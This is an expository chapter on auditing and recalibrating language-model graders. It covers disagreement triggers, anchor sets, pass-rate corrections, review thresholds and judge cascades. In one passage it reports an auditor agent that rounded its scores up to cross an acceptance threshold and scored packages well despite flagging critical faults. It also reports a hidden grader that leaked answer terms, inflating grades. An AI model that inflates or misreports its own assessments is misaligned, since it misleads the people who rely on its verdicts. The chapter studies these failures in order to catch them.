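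2. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, judged the disputed items several times with different prompts. Items on which its verdicts agreed became training data.
3. The team removed duplicates and questions with no clear-cut answer. People then labelled the roughly 5,000 items still in dispute.

Most of these disputed items were incorrect answers, so in most disputes the mistaken verdict was the pass. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that language-model judges tend to pass wrong answers, which fits the leniency that Jain and colleagues measured.

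This is weaker evidence for a disagreement trigger than it may appear. The team didn't report the exact share of disputed answers that were incorrect, or compare it with the share among answers on which the judges agreed. Many of the questions came from very hard tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where models were usually wrong at the time. If most of the undisputed answers were also wrong, disagreement would be a poor sign of an incorrect answer. It would also be unsafe to fail every disputed item, since 39 percent of the 2,817 items in the final benchmark were correct. That figure overstates the original share, though, because the team had removed many similar incorrect answers to balance the labels.

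Knowing why the judges disagreed is just as useful. Often, the right verdict depended on a detail of the question. For example, an unsimplified formula equivalent to the reference answer is normally correct, but it is wrong if the question asked for the simplest form. Other questions were faulty, with missing text or a wrong reference answer. The annotators marked these items as invalid, which they could not have done by counting pass and fail votes.

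### Repeated runs of one judge

A team with only one judge model can run it several times on the same answer and calculate the share of runs that gave the most common grade. A low share suggests that the model is unsure.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used this share to decide when to defer to a person. They had Qwen 2.5-72B, an old open model, grade short answers to science questions ten times each. The system kept the most common grade only if enough runs agreed, and otherwise withheld it. The thresholds they tried ranged from 55 percent, which requires at least six of the ten runs to agree, to 95 percent, which requires all ten.

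The last column below is a calculation from their figures.

| Grading scheme | Threshold | Answers the model graded | Accuracy on those answers | Wrong grades per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% | 22.2 |
| Correct or incorrect | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 16.2 |
| Five categories | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% | 37.8 |
| Five categories | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% | 19.4 |

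Deferral helped with the simple scheme. The stricter threshold withheld 13 percent of the grades that the looser one had allowed, and this removed 27 percent of the errors. Only about half of those withheld grades were correct, so they were good candidates for review.

The results for five categories are much weaker. The stricter threshold withheld 42 percent of the grades and removed 49 percent of the errors. Withholding the same number of grades at random would have removed about 42 percent. Even when all ten runs agreed, more than a third of the grades were wrong.

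Repeated runs can't expose a stable bias like the one Deng and colleagues found in this model, which was generally more lenient than the human graders and often called irrelevant answers partially correct. Ten runs also cost ten times as much as one, and the money may be better spent on a second opinion from a different source.

The study doesn't follow answers after the model defers them, so the accuracy figures cover only the answers the model kept. If people had graded all the deferred answers correctly, overall accuracy at the strictest threshold would have been about 84 percent with two categories and 81 percent with five. Those are upper limits, since people make mistakes too, especially on answers that are hard to classify.

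### Findings that contradict the score

Many graders write down the faults they find before they give a score, which makes it possible to check a single grade for consistency without a second judge. The check measures the difference between the score given and the score the rubric requires for those faults.

Gemini gave the trigonometry answer 11 despite identifying a "Major Error" in it, while the expert gave it 2. A rule that stopped awarding marks after a major error would probably have brought Gemini's grade much closer to the expert's.

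*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. It proposes that researchers publish their work as structured packages of claims, code, evidence and records of failed attempts. The proposed system includes an auditor, a language-model agent that lists a package's faults by severity, then scores the package from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as whether the evidence supports the claims. The auditor also gives an overall grade, which depends partly on the average of those scores.

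To test the auditor, the team made packages from 23 machine-learning papers and planted five errors in each. The auditor found 95 of the 115 errors, or 83 percent. It caught every exaggerated claim, every claim that cited a non-existent experiment, and every claim that recommended an approach that the package elsewhere listed as a dead end.

The auditor's scores were much less reliable than its findings. In 17 of the 23 packages, it rounded its overall average up just enough to cross the acceptance threshold. In 22, it flagged the claim about the dead end as a critical fault but still gave the package a 3 or 4 for how well its claims matched its research record. The rubric called for a 1 when the record contradicted the claims.

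Liu and colleagues conclude that language models should produce findings and ordinary code should compute the verdict from them. Suppose acceptance requires an average of at least 3.8 and the six scores are 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. Their average is 3.67, so the code rejects the package even if the auditor reports 3.8. If a critical finding then forces one of the 4s down to 1, the average drops to 3.17. Computing the verdict in code prevents the auditor from rounding the average up to the threshold or reporting a critical fault without letting it affect the verdict.

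The team has not yet tested this remedy, and a score computed from the findings would carry over any errors in them. The auditor caught only 5 of the 23 planted experiments that were listed as supporting a non-existent claim. When it missed one, the list of findings and the score were both too favourable, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The team suggests finding such errors with a simple program that checks every cross-reference. The test also counted only the planted errors that the auditor found, not any false positives, and each false positive would lower a computed score.

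### Automatic overrides and reviews

When a trigger flags a pass, an operator can leave the grade alone, replace it automatically or ask someone to review it. The best choice depends on how often flagged passes are really bad and on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of flagged passes that are bad, *P* the cost of a false pass, *F* the cost of a false fail and *R* the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, the average cost for each flagged pass is:

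- *qP* for leaving the grade alone;
- (1 − *q*)*F* for overriding it automatically;
- *R* for a review.

For the four-vote veto on programming feedback, *q* was about 0.36, so automatically overriding the grade would be better than leaving it alone only if a false pass cost at least 1.8 times as much as a false fail. Suppose a false pass costs 10 units and a false fail costs 5. Leaving the grade alone then costs 3.6 units on average and overriding it costs 3.2, so a review is best if it costs less than 3.2. *q* changes with the threshold, and estimating it requires a sample of flagged items with trusted labels.

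An automatic override makes most sense when the evidence behind the disagreement is conclusive. If an auditor reports an average of 3.8 but its own scores average 3.67, the correction needs no human review. Retrieved evidence can be nearly as conclusive for factual questions, as it was in the memory experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. A failed software test is usually good evidence too, but a faulty test can reject a correct program.

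A disagreement between opinions should normally only trigger a review, because it doesn't show which opinion is right. This applies to a gap between two models' scores, a split vote and a grade that changes between runs. The ETS check worked even though e-rater was biased, because a disagreement could only trigger another reading. If e-rater's score had replaced the reader's whenever the two differed, its bias would have directly affected the results.

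The rules for overriding a grade should also depend on whether the change raises or lowers it. A school might reasonably let a checker raise a grade automatically but require a person to approve any reduction, since an unfair reduction harms the student. For software that could damage a live system, the sensible default is the opposite, and a few rejections should block release until someone has looked at the code. This block is also an automatic override, but it is temporary, so a false alarm causes a delay rather than a permanently wrong verdict.

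Reviewers should ideally grade the work before they see the disputed scores, so that neither score influences them. They can then read the judges' reasons, which may point to an error they missed. They also need options beyond the two grades because, as the annotators for *CompassVerifier* found, the fault sometimes lies in the question or the reference answer. The right response is then to correct the fault and regrade every answer to that question.

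## Detecting and recalibrating a grader that scores too high

Overriding a grade doesn't change the grader, so it may make the same mistake on the next batch. An operator can check whether the grader is at fault by comparing its scores with trusted ones.

### A random sample with two grades

The usual method is an audit. The operator takes a random sample of everything the grader has scored, and a trusted checker, normally a person, grades the sample without seeing the grader's scores. Using the checker's grades as the reference, the operator can calculate the mean signed gap and the false-pass and false-fail rates. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the mean signed gap is the grader's pass rate minus the checker's.

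When bad work is rare, the false-pass rate is hard to estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 pieces of programming feedback, only 75 were bad. A random audit of 200 would contain about 15 bad pieces, and the grader would pass about 11 of them. With only about 15 bad pieces, the margin of error on the false-pass rate is more than 20 percentage points.

Reusing items that people have already reviewed because a trigger flagged them would save money but give the wrong rates, even if every reviewer is right. Suppose a checker misjudges 10 percent of the 1,000 pieces, independently of the grader, and the trigger flags every disagreement between the two. The trigger would then flag about 174 pieces.

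| | All 1,000 pieces | The 174 flagged pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Share that is bad | 7.5% | 30% |
| Grader's false-pass rate | 75% | 96% |
| Grader's false-fail rate | 4% | 27% |

The grader looks much worse on the flagged pieces because the trigger selects the ones it probably got wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that which items humans label doesn't depend on the true label or the grader's verdict. Flagged pieces can still help if reviewers also check a random sample of the rest. For example, if they check all 174 flagged pieces and a random tenth of the others, each unflagged piece they check should count ten times.

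A grader that reports few faults still needs an audit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model grader that monitored transaction agents in live use. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns. The paper argues that when such a grader reports almost no faults, the true fault rate remains unknown until people independently label some of the conversations.

### Twelve models marking the same essays

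*LLM Judges as Raters*, by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, uses methods for auditing human examiners to audit language models. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to select flattering results.

Twelve models from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked out of 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays, each with marks from two trained human raters. Every model scored every essay at least three times. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

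The table gives the results for five of the models on the Brazilian essays.

| Model | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest model differed by 219 points on average, yet all 12 correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding 100 points to every score doesn't change it. A team that picks its grader by correlation alone therefore can't tell how generous the grader is. Opus 4.6, for example, had the highest correlation but was also one of the three harshest models.

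Llama 3.3 was the only lenient model. The other 11 scored the Brazilian essays lower than people did. All 11 models that marked the English essays were also harsher than the trained raters, by 12 to 31 percent of the score range on average, while the two human raters differed by about 1 percent. An operator who lowered these scores on the assumption that language models inflate grades would have made them less accurate.

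The Brazilian reference scores came from essay-correction websites, with no record of who marked each essay, so the zero point in the table is uncertain, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on that zero point.

A grader that is harsh on average can still inflate weak work. On the Brazilian essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the bottom group includes essays that the human marker scored too low by chance. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the models' scores with the other rater's. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The signed gap is therefore worth calculating separately for weak, middling and strong work.

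### Repeated runs of a biased grader

Averaging repeated runs reduces a grader's random variation but not its bias. On the Brazilian essays, this variation had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging ten runs would cut that to about 14, but Sonnet 4.6 would still be 189 points too harsh. Nine of the 12 models met a conventional standard of consistency with one run, and the other three needed two.

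The models were consistent but not accurate. For each set of English essays, Sunkavalli compared the models' errors with the typical difference between the two human raters. Even the best model did worse than a second human rater on three of the four sets.

### Anchor sets and version changes

A grader's severity can also change when its provider releases a new version. The same study compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

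| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest shift was 13 percent of the scale, and newer versions were not consistently harsher or more lenient. Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may explain part of these shifts. Agreement with people also changed measurably in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change.

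If average scores rise during a school year, the students may have improved or the grader may have become more lenient. An anchor set, which is a fixed set of items with trusted grades, can distinguish the two. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system that mixes anchors into the live work at regular intervals and has the current grader score them again. Because the anchors' text and human labels never change, better essays raise only the live scores, while a more lenient grader raises the anchor scores too.

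An anchor set can be small because each essay is compared with itself. In resampling tests, Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. The fifth, a 19-point shift between the Opus versions, required about 100 essays. The change in score varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of at least 47 points, so an average over 20 essays is uncertain by 10 points or more, too much to detect a 19-point shift reliably. An operator who repeats the test after every batch must also allow for the extra false alarms.

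Anchors reveal changes in the grader only on the kind of work they contain. If students discover a style that the grader overrates, live grades will rise while the anchor scores stay the same, so random audits of new work are still necessary.

### Recalibrating scores from anchor essays

The simplest recalibration subtracts the mean signed gap on the anchors from every later score. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the anchor set. The table shows the models' typical (root-mean-square) error in points out of 1,000.

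| Calibration | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the mean gap | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the mean gap | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the mean gap | 100 | 160 |
| Shift and stretch the scale | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

Using 30 anchor essays gave nearly all the improvement that using 100 did. The remaining error is large because subtracting a constant can't help when the model ranks essays differently from the human marker. The most flexible method did worse than the simple ones because it fitted quirks of the anchor essays.

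With a pass mark of 600 and no calibration, Nova Lite, a harsh model, wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 percent, compared with the human scores. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. The total share of wrong decisions fell from 57 to 26 percent, but most of the remaining errors were inflated grades. Sunkavalli concluded that none of these models should decide passes and fails on its own, even after calibration.

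Calibrating each version separately worked better for comparing groups. Without it, a class whose essays were graded by Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next would appear to have declined by 133 points. With 100 anchors for each version, the false decline averaged 0.1 points, and any one calibration would usually be within 13 points of the truth.

Sunkavalli added these tests after registering the study, so they are more exploratory than the main results. The corrections also may not carry over to another exam. Replacing the five ENEM criteria with a single overall score made some models substantially harsher or more lenient on the same essays, so the anchors should be scored with the same rubric as the live work.

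### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes the operator needs only the overall share of good work, for instance to compare two products. The earlier formula for the expected pass rate can then be run backwards. Let θ be the true share of good work, *p* the observed pass rate, *t* the true-pass rate (the share of good work that passes) and *f* the false-pass rate. Passes come from good and bad work, so

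$$p = t\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta) = f + (t-f)\,\theta.$$

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *t* − *f* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a grader passes 96 percent of good work and 75 percent of bad work, roughly like the lenient judges that Jain and colleagues tested. If it passes 90 percent of all work, the true share of good work is (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 71 percent.

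If the false-pass rate is really 80 percent, the estimated share of good work becomes 0.10 / 0.16, or 62.5 percent. A five-point error in one input has changed the result by nine points because the denominator, *t* − *f*, is small. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. With the original error rates, J is 0.21, so dividing by it makes any error in the observed pass rate almost five times larger, and an observed pass rate of 74 percent would give a negative share of good work.

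The correction is much safer with a grader that discriminates well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of review comments on scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, the model correctly classified 87.1 percent of the similar pairs and 96.8 percent of the others, which gives a J of 0.84. If it classified 10 percent of a large collection as similar, the corrected figure would be about 8 percent. The paper applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming that the error rates were the same throughout.

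### When error rates differ between models

That assumption can fail badly when a grader compares two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, meaning it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

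| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Pass-rate correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Pass-rate correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the estimated difference between them much worse than the raw result, and its interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, a different correction, identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

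Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A low J or a clear difference is a reason to weaken the conclusion, but the correction can be wrong even when both look reassuring. In mathematics, J was higher for both models and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a confident lead of 8.9 points when the two models were practically tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimate that allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups of outputs.

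### Regression across many graders

Jain and colleagues used regression to estimate the error rates of all 14 judges together. Each of the 14 models generated feedback on student programs and judged the feedback from all 14, which gave 196 observed pass rates. The regression treats each pass rate as the result of the generator's share of valid feedback and the judge's two error rates, as in the formula above. It fits the 42 unknown values (14 shares and 28 error rates) to the 196 observations.

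Lenient judges and good feedback can produce the same pass rates, so the fit alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The method therefore penalised solutions that departed from human labels for some of the generators. Without human labels, the largest error in an estimated share was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one generator, the method matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its error was 1.2 points.

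The last figure is less impressive than it looks. Only six generators had human labels, so each test used five for calibration and one for testing. Their true shares were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8 and 95.4 percent. Guessing that the sixth generator matched the average of the other five would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every generator, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

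### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the error rates. It takes the grader's average score on a large set of work and subtracts the mean signed gap from a random sample that people have also graded:

$$\hat\theta = \bar G_{\text{large}} - \overline{(G-H)}_{\text{sample}}.$$

Suppose a grader passes 90 percent of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, it passes 182 (91 percent) and people pass 144 (72 percent), a gap of 19 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from 90 percent gives an estimate that people would pass 71 percent of the 10,000. The same method works for scores in points, using the mean difference between the grader's score and the human's.

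A tuned version gives the grader less weight when its scores predict the human scores poorly. The table compares the methods for the lenient grader from the worked example, with J = 0.21. It uses the standard variance formulas and assumes 200 randomly sampled human labels and unlimited grader verdicts.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Ignore the grader and use the 200 human verdicts | ±6.3 points |
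| Pass-rate correction | ±18.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.3 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points |

With this grader, the pass-rate correction gives an estimate three times less precise than ignoring the grader would. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the pass-rate correction in large samples.

The pass-rate correction has an advantage when the human labels are old. Suppose the share of good answers drops from 71 to 50 percent while the grader's error rates stay the same. The grader would now pass 85.5 percent. Subtracting the old gap of about 19 points gives roughly 67 percent, far too high, while the pass-rate formula gives (0.855 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 50 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours the pass-rate correction for this reason. The best choice depends on whether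 the operator can get fresh labels for each batch. If not, the operator needs good reason to believe that the grader's error rates haven't changed.

### How many human labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings for pass/fail scores. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased correction based on a random sample of labels can make those labels worth more than

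$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, however many verdicts the grader supplies. For the lenient grader in the table, ρ² is 0.10, so 200 human labels are worth at most about 222.

The limit is especially strict for new models that outperform the grader. If the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed, for example from 1,000 to 500. In tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot replies, graders could have cut the number of labels by more than half only when strong models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

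High raw agreement doesn't guarantee a saving. Dorner and colleagues also showed that a grader that agrees with people 85 percent of the time could overstate or understate a pass rate by up to 15 percentage points.

Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when someone has trained a specialised grader. Even then, the human labels alone may give a better estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested this for the pass-rate correction. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' replies, none of the seven judges gave a better estimate than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

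### A chat-based exam with too many top grades

Measuring how much a grader inflates scores doesn't explain why it does so. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) describe a typed version of an oral exam that they tried in a small university course on AI. One language-model agent interviewed the student. A second agent, hidden from the student, updated the grades after every message and told the interviewer what to ask next. The rubric gave full credit only for knowledge that students volunteered without detailed hints.

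Before using the system, Challen and Zilles tested it on 11 simulated students, including some that tried to extract answers or manipulate the grader. All 11 received the expected grade. The real students then completed 40 graded attempts, and the system awarded 20 top grades.

After the course, Claude Fable 5 re-graded the attempts from the complete transcripts and gave only two top grades. On a four-grade scale, it matched GPT-5.2's original grade in 35 percent of cases and came within one grade in 80 percent. Almost any check for disagreement between the graders would have flagged this. The obvious explanation was that GPT-5.2 was a more lenient model.

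Challen and Zilles tested this by having GPT-5.2 re-grade the complete transcripts too. It agreed exactly with Claude on 65 percent of attempts but with its own original grades on only about a third. The model was the same, so most of the difference came from grading turn by turn. When grading that way, GPT-5.2 had given too much credit for answers that students gave only after detailed hints.

A new simulated student, which knew everything but revealed only one fact per question, helped to explain how this happened. It should have received at most the second-highest grade, but the original system gave it the highest. While trying to draw out more detail, the hidden grader had passed terms from the reference answer to the interviewer, whose questions then gave the student hints. When the system graded the finished transcript instead, the same student received the third-highest grade.

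The audit doesn't prove that the re-grades were right. Challen and Zilles each graded ten of the transcripts without seeing the machine's grades, and they agreed exactly on six. One of them was more lenient than both re-grading models, while the other's grades overlapped with the models' grades. They had also chosen a sample with more disagreements than usual, so the sample can't show how accurate the original grades were overall.

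The audit still changed Challen and Zilles's plans. They now plan to take the final grade from a fresh reading of the whole transcript, and to have the instructor review any attempt where it differs from the turn-by-turn grade. Switching to Claude would probably have left the fault in place, and lowering every grade by a fixed amount would have punished students who needed no hints. Challen and Zilles also added the new simulated student to their tests.

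### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what has gone wrong.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the numbers | The grader orders work well but is too lenient, or only an overall rate matters | It can't repair the order of individual items |
| Rewrite the rubric or grading procedure | Reviewers can identify a rule that the grader misapplies | It may change grades that were already right |
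| Change the model | The grader can't distinguish good work from bad | The new model brings its own bias |
| Re-grade past work | People need to compare old scores with new ones, and the order has changed | It helps only if the new grader is better |

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a sensible rule for replacing one grader with another. The operator runs the new grader on anchors from the same kind of work. If the scores have only moved up or down, adjusting them is enough. If the anchors' ranking has changed, the operator needs to re-score the old work, because no single adjustment can restore the order. If the new grader can no longer tell the anchors apart, the operator should withhold its scores.

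Correcting the numbers takes little work and is easy to reverse, which makes it a good temporary measure. But correcting a pass rate from 90 to 71 percent doesn't identify which passes were wrong. The corrected rate is enough for a report on a product's quality, but not for a student who wants to know their grade.

Rewriting a rubric can fix the cause, but even small changes can have side effects. When Challen and Zilles changed the rule for ending a conversation, the grades of the weaker simulated students also shifted. They caught this in testing, before the new version reached the class. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the ranking of models by harshness, but rewording the English one changed it considerably. Any edit to the instructions, like a change of model, is therefore a reason to score the anchors again.

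Re-grading old work rarely takes much compute, but it requires the original work and may affect decisions that people have already acted on. An operator comparing products can re-grade the old results, but a school that discovers it gave too many top grades might reasonably let them stand, correct the averages it publishes, and use the new grader only for later exams.

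## Setting thresholds to balance false alarms and missed errors

When a trigger's threshold is low, few inflated grades get through, but reviewers spend much of their time checking sound ones. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms and the reviewers' workload, but lets more inflated grades through.

The number of false alarms per caught error depends heavily on how common inflated grades are. Suppose a grader has passed 10,000 answers, and 500 of those passes (5 percent) are inflated. A trigger flags 80 percent of the inflated passes and, by mistake, 5 percent of the 9,500 sound ones. That makes 400 correct flags and 475 false alarms, so 46 percent of the flags are correct. If only 1 percent of the passes are inflated, the same trigger produces 80 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only 14 percent are correct.

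The trigger's precision is the share of its flags that are right. Its sensitivity, the share of inflated grades it flags, is 80 percent in both cases. The table shows how precision and sensitivity change with the threshold. It assumes that the signed gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, around an average of 0 points for sound grades and 2.49 points for inflated ones.

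| Threshold (points) | Sensitivity | Sound grades flagged | Precision if 5% are inflated | Precision if 1% are inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 93% | 15.9% | 24% | 6% |
| 1.64 | 80% | 5.0% | 46% | 14% |
| 2.33 | 56% | 1.0% | 75% | 36% |
| 3.00 | 30% | 0.1% | 92% | 69% |

Plotting the second column against the third for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen inflated grade has a larger gap than a randomly chosen sound one. Here the area is about 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the curve doesn't account for the base rate, so a team that knows only the area can't tell whether its reviewers will face mostly real errors or mostly false alarms.

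If a team doesn't choose a threshold, the grader's instructions set one by default. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial programs that write clinical notes, in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. It also cites a paediatric study in which model judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, when asked for a simple pass or fail, passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. The judges may have been able to rank the answers but applied the wrong threshold. If so, a team would do better to collect the graded scores and set the threshold itself.

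### When a review is worth its cost

The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. As before, leaving a grade alone costs *qP* on average and reviewing it costs *R*, where *P* is the cost of a false pass and *q* is now the chance that one particular pass is inflated. A review is therefore worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{R}{P}.$$

If missing an error is five times as bad as having to do a review, reviewers should check any pass with more than a 20 percent chance of being inflated.

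This rule applies to the chance that a grade right at the threshold is wrong, which is easy to confuse with the average over all flags. With 5 percent of passes inflated and a threshold of 1.64 points, 46 percent of the flags are right, but that average includes grades with very large gaps. A pass with a gap of exactly 1.64 has only about a one-in-eight chance of being inflated, which is too low to justify a review. The threshold should be about 1.87 points, where that chance reaches 20 percent.

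When only 1 percent of passes are inflated, the right threshold rises to about 2.53 points. At 1.64, 575 reviews would use 1,150 units, more than the 800 units saved by preventing 80 errors. At 2.53, about 104 reviews use 208 units and prevent 48 errors worth 480. So when inflated passes are rare, it makes sense to raise the threshold before giving up on reviewing.

Operators can estimate these quantities from ordinary records. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, multiplies total review time by the reviewers' hourly rate, then chooses the cheapest threshold on a held-out set of decisions. The cost of a missed error is harder to estimate and may vary greatly between items. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that when reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, they should consider how much harm each error would do and whether a review could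 fix it, as well as risk. In its test, though, ranking by risk alone did nearly as well on one measure of exposure to wrong answers when reviewers could check 20 percent of cases.

The rule assumes that the review settles the matter. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops this assumption. If a reviewed grade still has a probability *e* of being wrong, a review costs *R* + *eP* on average, and the rule becomes

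$$q > \frac{R}{P} + e.$$

With *e* at 10 percent, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 30 percent. If the right-hand side reaches 1, review is never worthwhile. The leftover error can be large, especially if reviewers see the machine's verdict first. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

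### A threshold with a guarantee

The cost rule needs a probability, and a model's own confidence is often a poor estimate of it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared its confidence with how often it agreed with people. The two differed by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because the model was overconfident.

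Their method uses labelled data to find how high a judge's confidence must be before people can rely on its verdict. The user chooses α, the tolerable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the tolerable chance that the method will exceed that rate. With α and δ both at 10 percent, the procedure for one judge is as follows.

1. Collect a random sample of comparisons that people have already judged. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
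2. Have the model judge each comparison and record its confidence.
3. Start with a very high threshold. Count the verdicts whose confidence reaches it and the share of those that disagree with people.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate, using the exact binomial distribution. The bound is the highest rate that would still have at least a 10 percent chance of producing so few disagreements.
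5. If the bound is at most 10 percent, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
6. From then on, accept only verdicts whose confidence reaches that threshold.

Suppose that at one threshold the model accepts 200 comparisons and disagrees with people on 12, or 6 percent. The upper bound is about 8.8 percent, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, the model accepts 300 and disagrees on 25. The observed rate of 8.3 percent is still under the target, but the upper bound is about 10.8 percent, so the procedure stops and keeps the earlier threshold.

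Testing many thresholds normally increases the risk of passing a bad one by luck, but testing them in a fixed order prevents this. The procedure can choose a threshold that is too low only if it passes the earliest threshold in the sequence that misses the target, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Jung and colleagues also improved the confidence measure. They simulated five annotators by prompting the model five times, each time with five examples of one person's past choices, and averaged the results. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. On the chatbot answers, this cut the average error in GPT-4's confidence from about 22 points to under 10. The guarantee would hold with a worse measure, but the model would have to withhold more verdicts.

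The full system is a cascade in which a cheap model judges each comparison first and passes it to a stronger one if its own confidence is too low. Each model gets its own threshold, calibrated on the items that earlier models left undecided, and the models share the 10 percent failure allowance equally. The table gives results for summaries of online posts, with a target of 90 percent agreement, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

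| Method | Comparisons judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Lowest threshold with observed disagreement under 10%, GPT-4 | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, thresholds set by the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show why the bound matters. Both methods withheld over 40 percent of the verdicts, but the one that relied on the observed rate missed its target about half the time. It picks a threshold where the observed rate only just meets the target, so whether the method succeeds depends on chance variation in the sample.

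*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev as a first judge and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6. With about 100 labelled examples, using a confidence bound to set the threshold cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 to 5 percent. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and saved a quarter of its fee. It had to escalate 74 percent of the pairs because Jev alone was 14 points less accurate on them.

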